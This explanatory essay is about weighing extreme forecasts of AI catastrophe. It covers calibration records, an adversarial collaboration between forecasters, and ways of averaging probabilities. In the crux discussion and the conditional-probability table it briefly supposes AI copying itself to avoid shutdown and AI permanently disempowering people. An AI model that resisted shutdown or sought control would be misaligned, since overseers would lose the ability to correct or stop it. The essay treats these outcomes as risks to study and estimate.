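Other scorecards are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Judging whether those predictions were overconfident would also require the probability behind each one. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided.

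None of these grades tests the alarming part of a scenario, because someone who expects superintelligence to be safe could have written the same account of 2025 as someone who expects it to kill everyone.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is one area where AI has far exceeded cautious forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040.

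On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the checks confirmed it. Six months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a geometric conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

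The panel was right to put the chance above 50%, but it underestimated the speed of progress. A person who gives 60% by 2040 can't give more than 60% by 2027, and would normally give much less. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were no bolder, giving a 38% chance in November 2025 on the question *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). On a stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was December 2035. The proof may not count as independent work, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

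Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The proof shows that the panel underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but not that the company leaders are right about everything else. The experts also disagreed widely, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. In a later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast for a test of very hard programming problems was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030.

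Claude has now helped to find a proof that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined their fictional AI, Sable, could find, and people are still in charge. This is mild evidence that an AI can be brilliant at mathematics well before it can defeat humanity. If so, people have more time to study such systems than they do in the story. It doesn't refute the story, which was only an example.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

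People were overconfident about AI long before language models. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which said when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each of those to a single date. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, with no sign of converging.

Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem important but won't be tested until late in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found less support for a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions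 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

These patterns suggest that experts and non-experts were guessing in similar ways. They don't prove that the two groups were equally inaccurate, since human-level AI hadn't arrived and many of the predicted dates were still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala recommended being much less certain about any date, partly because people who forecast human-level AI get no quick feedback.

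Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished two kinds of progress. People are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, such as faster computer chips, but bad at predicting insights. As an example of an unpredictable insight, Armstrong and Sotala gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they took the problem's age as a hint that it wasn't about to be solved. The proof came 14 years later, which is soon for a problem that had been open since 1859 but compatible with their main advice to use very wide ranges for anything that needs an insight.

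### Confident denials

Failed predictions that AI was just around the corner are well known, but confident denials have also failed. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay about such mistakes, gives three examples:

- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". A nuclear reactor first generated electricity 18 years later.
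- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew two years later.
- The mathematician George Pólya thought nobody could ever build a machine that draws conclusions about what is probable. Computer scientists were doing so within about 34 years.

In a more recent example, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers prizes for solving the Millennium problems, said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to contribute anything serious to them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came 17 months later.

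The essay's explanation is that experts who can't see how to solve a problem mistake their own ignorance for evidence that the solution is far away. Ignorance should instead widen a forecast's range in both directions. Someone can't consistently say both that the future of technology is very hard to predict and that a particular invention is certainly more than fifty years off. A commenter added that both statements sound like serious scientific caution, so people may not notice the conflict.

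Skeptics make a similar mistake about outcomes if they say nobody knows what human-level AI will do and then conclude that it has practically no chance of causing a catastrophe. Pessimists can make it too, if they treat not knowing how to control a superintelligence as proof that nobody will find out how.

Three or four striking quotations can't show how often denials turn out to be wrong. Readers objected that the essay left out correct pessimism, such as doubts about cheap flying cars, and successes that people expected, such as the Moon landing. The essay's author also withdrew an accusation that scientists he knew were overconfident, because he hadn't checked their other predictions. The examples still show that a leading expert's "never", or "not for fifty years", deserves much less than 99% confidence when the obstacle is a missing insight.

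### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Critics of the view that AI will almost certainly bring doom often point to the forecasting record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate. After Yudkowsky wrote that people could hope only to "die with dignity", the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected examples of Yudkowsky's dramatic predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

The earliest of these forecasts is from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, by 2010, and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he argued that a small team with little computing power could use a few deep insights to write a program that would improve itself until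 it transformed the world. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. AI has since advanced mainly through enormous amounts of computing power and data, both of which Hanson had emphasized more than Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky's case for AI risk in the early 2010s had important gaps, such as its reliance on a very sudden leap in AI ability. Yudkowsky remembers putting the probability of doom at around 50% at the time, which Garfinkel thinks was higher than those arguments justified. This example is more disputable because the outcome isn't known, so readers have to judge the arguments for themselves.

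The prediction about nanotechnology is the most relevant because it resembles Yudkowsky's current view of AI. Both say that a new technology will arrive soon and that extinction will follow unless people do something extraordinary. The prediction failed because such nanotechnology didn't arrive by 2010, so the claim that it would kill everyone was never tested. Even this example is better evidence that he was overconfident about how soon technology would arrive than that he was wrong about its consequences.

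Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that a complete review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. A reader of the link-post to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* asked why Garfinkel had published a list that he knew was selective. Garfinkel defended publishing it by saying that Yudkowsky is highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes.

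In the longest exchange under the post, a critic argued that anyone who does original work will have a mixed track record, and that most thinkers who haven't made such mistakes have never made big claims. He thought Yudkowsky had been one of the best few thinkers on a very difficult topic, though probably overconfident. Garfinkel replied that being innovative and giving accurate probabilities are different skills, and that his post was about the second.

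Both have a point. Yudkowsky recognized decades ago that advanced AI could be extremely important and dangerous, when few others took the idea seriously. But a person can be right that a risk deserves attention and still greatly overestimate its probability. How much the misses should count against him depends on how many predictions he made in total, which nobody has counted. If an overconfident person would almost certainly have made three such misses in 25 years of bold writing, and a well-calibrated person would have done so half the time, the list favors overconfidence by a Bayes factor of only about 2.

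Yudkowsky's opponents have also made bad forecasts. In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people enter facts and rules, which Garfinkel now considers a clear dead end. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson in some other respects. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal have excellent records on other questions, but they were still surprised within three years.

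### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting something dramatic can be evidence of poor judgment. Forecasters who do so usually gain a reputation for insight anyway.

A simplified version of their reasoning starts with 1,000 new products, 10 of which will become big hits. Early signs look promising for 8 of the 10 hits and for 99 of the 990 other products, so only 8 of the 107 promising products, or about 7%, will succeed. A careful forecaster takes this into account and never predicts a hit, while one who overreacts to promising signs predicts 107 hits.

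The careful forecaster is wrong about 10 products out of 1,000, and the overreacting one is wrong about 101. But the overreacting forecaster predicted 8 of the 10 hits and the careful one predicted none, so anyone who hires forecasters for having predicted a hit will hire the worse one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's warning that judging forecasters this way can lead to "forecaster of the year" awards for a procession of cranks.

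Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?*, they used the survey's results from July 2002 to July 2005 and called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had by far the worst record. Denrell writes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that the economists closest to conventional opinion were the most accurate.

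The economists may have had incentives to stand out, as contestants in forecasting competitions do. But the effect would arise without such incentives, as long as extreme outcomes are rare, the signs of them are unreliable, and some people react to the signs more strongly than others.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

The same problem arises when people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, because always predicting a catastrophe then becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this mathematical problem with two examples, the praise for economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis and the convictions that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. The earthquake killed 309 people, and a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their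 appeal, and the Supreme Court cleared them in 2015.

They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a knowable part and an unknowable part. The best possible forecaster predicts the knowable part. A second forecaster always predicts the long-run average of zero, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the best forecast. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better.

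| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is about ten times the best forecaster's, but on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is smaller. Those outcomes are high partly because unknowable factors happened to push them up, and the extremist's constant exaggeration makes up for this by accident.

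The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. Grouping them this way shows that when the extremist predicted a high value, the result was on average 2.5 lower than the prediction. For probability forecasts, statisticians can also use proper scoring rules that give more weight to extreme outcomes. These rules still count cases where nothing extreme happened, so a forecaster can't do well just by predicting disaster every time.

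### When the event can happen only once

These findings apply only partly to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Denrell and Fang could compare each economist's famous successes with many ordinary forecasts by the same person. No forecast of AI catastrophe has yet come true, so there is no such success to distrust. Their result is more relevant to people whom others now trust about what AI will do because they predicted that it would become important. That one success could have come from insight or from a habit of making dramatic predictions, and only their other forecasts can help show which.

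The result also depends on how reliable the signs are. If early signs looked promising for 8 of the 10 hits but for only 1 of the 990 other products, 8 of the 9 promising products would succeed. Careful forecasters would also predict success for these products, and a correct prediction would be evidence of skill. People who are nearly certain of doom think the danger signs are this reliable, while their critics think similar signs would appear even if AI were going to be safe. We can't tell which side is right from statistics about economists.

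AI progress has also behaved differently from inflation or interest rates, which tend to return to normal. Someone who kept predicting faster progress than their colleagues between 2022 and 2026 would often have been right, because results in mathematics kept coming sooner than expected. A run of correct forecasts is much better evidence of skill than one famous success, though only of skill at forecasting progress. Denrell and Fang studied predictions of a single value rather than probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to something that others put at 1% hasn't predicted that it will happen, but can score better than they do if it happens, without losing much if it doesn't.

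Economists who predict crises get too much credit because people look back at their forecasts after a crisis. The most important difference with forecasts of extinction is that only survivors can look back on them, so forecasters who called extinction almost impossible will always seem to have been right.

Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence against forecasts of extinction from AI. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% in each of the next ten years, and another puts it at 0.01%. The first estimate implies a 90.4% chance that humanity survives the decade, and the second implies 99.9%. Survival would therefore favor the second estimate by a Bayes factor of only about 1.1, even though the two differ a hundredfold.

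Forecasts that give an event a very high probability by a near deadline are easier to test. Marcus Williams, for example, gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years, which leaves a 30% chance of survival. If the three years pass without regulation or a coordinated slowdown and people are still alive, that will favor a forecast that treated survival as nearly certain over his by a factor of about 3. The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence can't be tested this way until someone builds it.

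## How a skeptical reader can weigh an extreme forecast

A reader can reject a forecaster's probability and still learn a lot from the reasoning behind it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.5% may have noticed a real danger and exaggerated how likely it is. Someone who puts it at 0.1% may have noticed real obstacles to disaster and exaggerated how much they help. To use both, a reader can go through five steps:

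1. Separate the number from the analysis.
2. Judge each premise of the analysis.
3. Allow for the chance that the resulting estimate rests on a mistake.
4. Give the forecaster's view some weight alongside other people's, which produces an all-things-considered probability.
5. Ask whether the decision depends on the number.

Two examples of extreme forecasts are Yudkowsky's 99.5% chance of catastrophe and the 0.12% median forecast of a group of skeptics who spent weeks discussing AI with people who disagreed with them.

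### Separating the number from the analysis

The analysis that Yudkowsky and Soares published might help people make AI safer, though Yudkowsky's 99.5% figure can't. The analysis explains how training can give an AI goals nobody intended, and it makes a claim that applies if builders use something like current techniques. A developer who thinks 99.5% is far too high can still use the explanation to decide what to test, such as whether a model that behaves well in familiar situations also does so in strange ones.

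Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report the skeptics' reasons for their 0.12% forecast. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. They were also more inclined to think that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond well to the danger.

The forecast looks less reassuring because it covers only a narrow set of outcomes. An existential catastrophe in this project meant extinction by 2100, or a collapse that began by then and lasted at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. AI taking permanent control would not count if it left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes,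 including the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the skeptics' median was 30%, and the median of the group more concerned about AI was 40%.

The skeptics also expected AI to become powerful. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned group. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A reader who finds the skeptics sensible but doubts that AI would displace humans centuries after outperforming them should be much more worried than the skeptics were.

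*Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of this debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This is useful because a reader who disagrees with a forecaster only about a definition can accept the rest of the analysis.

### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

The skeptics' forecast came from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the subject. The organizers found the 11 concerned participants, all experts, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

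Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the course of the project, the skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small change had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

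The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a person who gives catastrophe a 25% chance. There is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of a worrying one, which would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the original 25%, because anyone who expects new evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

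One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

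The groups also had different cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their forecasts. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Progress on many AI abilities, which takes up much of the public argument, was not a strong crux for either group. A strong crux for both was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people would take such a change among trusted colleagues as a sign of surprising new evidence.

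Scientists in other fields also seldom change one another's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those researchers could often run an experiment together, which people who disagree about the year 2100 can't do. The failure of 22 such people to agree in eight weeks is therefore not strong evidence that either side was unreasonable.

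### Judging the premises

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to four issues: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how well society will respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. A reader can turn these into a chain of conditional questions and answer each one. The estimates below are for an imaginary reader who finds both sides partly convincing and counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe.

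| Question, assuming "yes" to the ones above it | A reason to say yes | A reason to say no | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI far surpass people in all important fields by 2100? | Software can improve quickly | Some tasks may need people for a long time | 70% |
| Will such AI have goals that conflict with human survival or control? | Developers can't write the goals in directly | They can train on human writing and correct mistakes | 40% |
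| Will society fail to stop it in time? | A clear warning may never come | People respond to dangers they can see | 50% |
| Could it kill or permanently disempower everyone? | More capable species have wiped out others | It would start without an army or factories | 70% |

The four estimates multiply to 9.8%. The reader has used arguments from both camps without adopting either camp's number, and can identify where they disagree with each.

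A chain like this has the weaknesses of any multi-step estimate, so the reader should also check it against a direct guess. The next step is to allow for the chance that the analysis is mistaken. Suppose the reader puts that chance at 20%, and would in that case fall back on 5%, the median from the survey of AI researchers. Their estimate hardly changes, going from 9.8% to about 9% (0.8 × 9.8% + 0.2 × 5%). With the same allowance, a reader who fully accepted Yudkowsky's analysis would come down from 99.5% to 81%, and one who accepted the skeptics' would go up from 0.12% to 1.1%.

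### How far to defer to people who disagree

The reader must then decide how to respond to well-informed people who have reached other conclusions. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well placed to judge a question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most prominent account of how peers should respond to disagreement is the equal weight view. On this view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own.

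The standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The one who got $43 should become much less sure of it and consider the two answers about equally likely. She shouldn't conclude that her friend is bad at arithmetic just because he got a different answer. She needs an independent reason to discount his answer, such as knowing that he has had more to drink.

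Critics of this view think it matters how good one's original evidence was. If a colleague suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4, it is sensible to suspect that something is wrong with the colleague. The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives an example in which the evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they compromise on 80%, they are still badly wrong. Two AI pessimists, or two optimists, who learned the same faulty argument could reassure each other in this way.

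But strong evidence doesn't always entitle people to ignore a disagreement. Someone can be almost certain that a friend's lottery ticket has lost, and still have good reason to change their mind when the friend checks the numbers and announces a win. Philosophers haven't settled the matter. One critic has written an "obituary" for conciliationism, the view that peers who disagree should move toward each other, but Martin Justin defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

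Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same priors, and who all know one another's credences and rationality, must end up with the same credence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors makes this result hard to apply to real disputes. That assumption certainly fails for the 22 participants, because the skeptics assumed slow change, while the concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

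Yudkowsky rejects "modest epistemology", roughly the view that people should treat their own reasoning as no better than that of others who feel equally sure. He gives the example of dreamers, who often believe they are awake. If a third of the moments at which people feel awake occurred in dreams, someone who ignored all other evidence would have to be one-third sure that they were asleep right now. But a person who is awake has other evidence, even if a dreamer would make the same claim. He also asks why atheists who accept modest epistemology don't move toward the view of most of the world's population, who believe in God. If they refuse, they are already using their own judgment about when to defer.

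He does defer to particular people. A colleague, Anna Salamon, once advised him to improvise a lesson and see what happened, but he spent about two months on a careful script, which failed. He had heard her reasons but trusted his own judgment, and he concluded from the failure that he should hesitate before disagreeing with her again.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good objection to a rule that makes people ignore specific evidence about who is more reliable. But the equal weight view allows such evidence, as long as it is independent of the disagreement. Someone who is 99.5% sure of catastrophe therefore needs a reason to trust their own judgment about AI far more than that of the many capable people who disagree. Knowing the rules of probability isn't enough, because many of those people know them too. A confident skeptic needs the same kind of reason.

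Most readers know less than the experts they are trying to judge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments and replies, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. For AI, all five are available but weak. For example, agreement counts for less when experts learned from the same few people, and the track records mostly concern technical progress. Such weak evidence is a reason to give weight to several forecasters, but not equal weight to everyone with an opinion.

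### Combining several forecasts

Two people who want to meet halfway between their forecasts can get different answers depending on how they average them. The midpoint between the concerned group's 20% and the skeptics' 0.12% is 10% if they average the probabilities, but 1.7% if they average the log-odds. The choice of method matters a lot when some forecasts are near 0 or 1.

Suppose four people give catastrophe probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 95%. Their mean is 28%. Their median, halfway between the two middle forecasts, is 7.5%. For the geometric mean of odds, a reader converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, and takes the fourth root because there are four forecasts:

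(2/98 × 5/95 × 10/90 × 95/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.218.

Odds of 0.218 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.218/1.218, or 18%. This is the same as averaging the log-odds. The table shows how each method's result changes when one forecast changes.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10% | 5.7% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 95% | 28% | 7.5% | 18% |
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 99.9% | 29% | 7.5% | 37% |
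| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 95% | 28% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

One pessimist raises the mean from 5.7% to 28% because the other three forecasts are close to zero. The pessimist's forecast is at least 85 percentage points above each of them, and no forecast can be that far below them. The pessimist contributes 95 of the 112 points that go into the average. For the same reason, an extreme optimist has hardly any influence on this group's mean, and replacing 2% with 0.01% lowers it by only half a percentage point.

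The mean is the right method if exactly one of the four has the right view of the problem and the reader has no idea which. There is then a one-in-four chance that the right answer is 95%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities, using the example of a reader who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

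The choice of how to average forecasts can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose one engineer says that a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing today, and another says one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 63,000, which might be low enough to risk crossing. The arithmetic mean gives 10%, which is closer to how a sensible person would treat the bridge, since one of the engineers has clearly made a serious mistake and it might be the one who said one in a billion.

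The geometric mean of odds suits forecasts from people who have all considered much the same evidence and honestly reported their overall view. Lohn, who calls it logarithmic pooling, describes it as a way to find a consensus among experts who have read the same articles. Its main advantage is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after a reader combines their forecasts. If all four people learn something that triples their odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of odds also triples, giving a probability of 40% in either order. The mean of their probabilities is 36% if they update first and 54% if the reader combines the forecasts first.

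Its weakness is that it doesn't adjust extreme forecasts for overconfidence. In the table, changing one person's forecast from 95% to 99.9% doubles the result, though few people could say what evidence would justify one number over the other. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

A reader who takes the median assumes that the order of the forecasts is informative but the distance between them isn't. This limits the effect of careless or exaggerated answers at either end, but the reader would also ignore the one person in four who had noticed a fatal flaw.

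On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median or the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy more than the choice among these methods did. Few of those questions resembled questions about human extinction, so the result is only a mild reason to prefer the geometric mean here.

An average forecast usually depends heavily on whose forecasts are included. If 99 researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 5.9%. But if a reader averages the forecasts of four famous people from a newspaper article, and one of them is the person who says 95%, that forecast gets a quarter of the weight without the reader having decided that it deserves so much.

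The reader can make this decision explicit by assigning a weight to each forecast. Suppose our imaginary reader gives half the weight to their own 9%, 30% to the researchers' median of 5%, and 10% each to Yudkowsky's 99.5% and the skeptics' 0.12%. A weighted mean gives 16%, and weighting the log-odds gives 10%, though both results are rough because the forecasts answer somewhat different questions. Without the two extreme forecasts, both methods would give between 7% and 8%, so including them raises the reader's estimate but leaves it far from certainty. The reader should use Yudkowsky's original 99.5%, not the 81% from the previous step, because the low weight already allows for the chance that he is wrong.

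### What 3%, 30% and 97% would justify

For many decisions, the difference between 10% and 16% doesn't matter. One of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

Some economic estimates support this, at least for spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the cases he modeled, even without counting future generations.

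By the same arithmetic, a program that removed a tenth of a 3% risk would be worth $30,000 per person. If the risk were 0.12%, the program would still be worth $1,200 per person, or around $400 billion for the United States. At 30% or 97%, it would be worth more than any country could pay. The probability therefore hardly affects whether to pay for good safety research. Whether the research would work matters much more, since a useless program is worth nothing at any level of risk.

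Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think governments should not rely on longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, because following one prominent argument for it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

A ban on superintelligence gives up the benefits as well as the risk. Suppose the only choice is between building it now and never building it. Success is one unit better than never building it, and catastrophe is *k* units worse. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building has a positive expected value when 1 − *p* is greater than *kp*, so a ban is better when *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*).

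| How bad catastrophe is, compared with how good success is | A ban is better above | At 3% | At 30% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% | Build | Build | Ban |
| 9 times as large | 10% | Build | Ban | Ban |
| 99 times as large | 1% | Ban | Ban | Ban |

The probability matters most in the first two rows. In the last row, even people who completely disagree about it should support the same policy.

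Real governments have more than two options, so forecasts of 30% and 97% lead to different policies. Suppose a mix of testing, security, safety research and slower development would remove three quarters of the risk, reducing 30% to 7.5% and 97% to about 24%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, the mix makes building acceptable to someone who started at 30%, but not to someone who started at 97%. People who give 97% also tend to doubt that any mix would reduce the risk that much. At 3%, building is acceptable even without these measures, but they are still worth adopting if the reduction in risk outweighs their drawbacks.

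A reader who can't decide between 3% and 30% therefore has good reason to support the mix of measures, but a permanent ban requires either a high probability or a strong view about what is at stake. A temporary halt falls in between. It sacrifices less than a permanent ban, and its value depends on how much safer AI would become during the halt.

A person's values could lead them to favor building superintelligence even if the chance of catastrophe were almost 97%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He argues that if only existing people count, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if all goes well. Building it raises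 their life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%.

Under that calculation, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is slightly better than a certain 40, and many people would refuse such a gamble. The calculation also gives no weight to future generations. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the best plan, under many assumptions, is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Better forecasts alone would not settle this dispute, because it also concerns whose lives count and who may take risks with them.

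### Mistakes a skeptical reader can make

Readers who distrust extreme forecasts can overcorrect by rejecting an argument because its author is too sure of it. If a forecaster's 99% predictions come true only 60% of the time, the forecaster is very poorly calibrated, but a 60% chance of catastrophe would still be an emergency. An author's overconfidence is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it is weak evidence about which premise is false.

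Another mistake is to judge moderate concern by the most extreme forecasts. A critic who refutes the claim that doom is certain hasn't shown that the AI researchers who put its probability at 5% or 10% are wrong. Some of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. A pessimist makes the same mistake by mocking someone who puts the risk at zero and then treating every estimate below 50% as refuted.

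A subtler mistake is to apply a fixed discount, such as halving every estimate of catastrophe. Forecasters who know about the discount have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the probability is 40%, and wants readers to agree, has to announce 80%, while a candid forecaster who announces 40% will persuade them of only 20%. Forecasters who think the probability is above 50% can't exaggerate enough to offset the discount, so they may all announce close to 100%. Readers then can't tell a belief of 55% from one of 95%. Nobody has measured how often forecasters behave this way, but readers can avoid encouraging it by basing the discount on a forecaster's evidence and record rather than on the size of the number.

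Halving also moves the lowest forecasts in the wrong direction, turning 0.12% into 0.06%. A reader should respond to an unreliable forecast by staying closer to what they would otherwise believe, not by moving toward zero. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a man of murder. The remaining 20% is not evidence that the man is innocent, because if the witness is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from the accusation. Similarly, ignoring Yudkowsky's 99.5% completely removes one reason to expect a catastrophe but doesn't give the reader any reason to expect safety.
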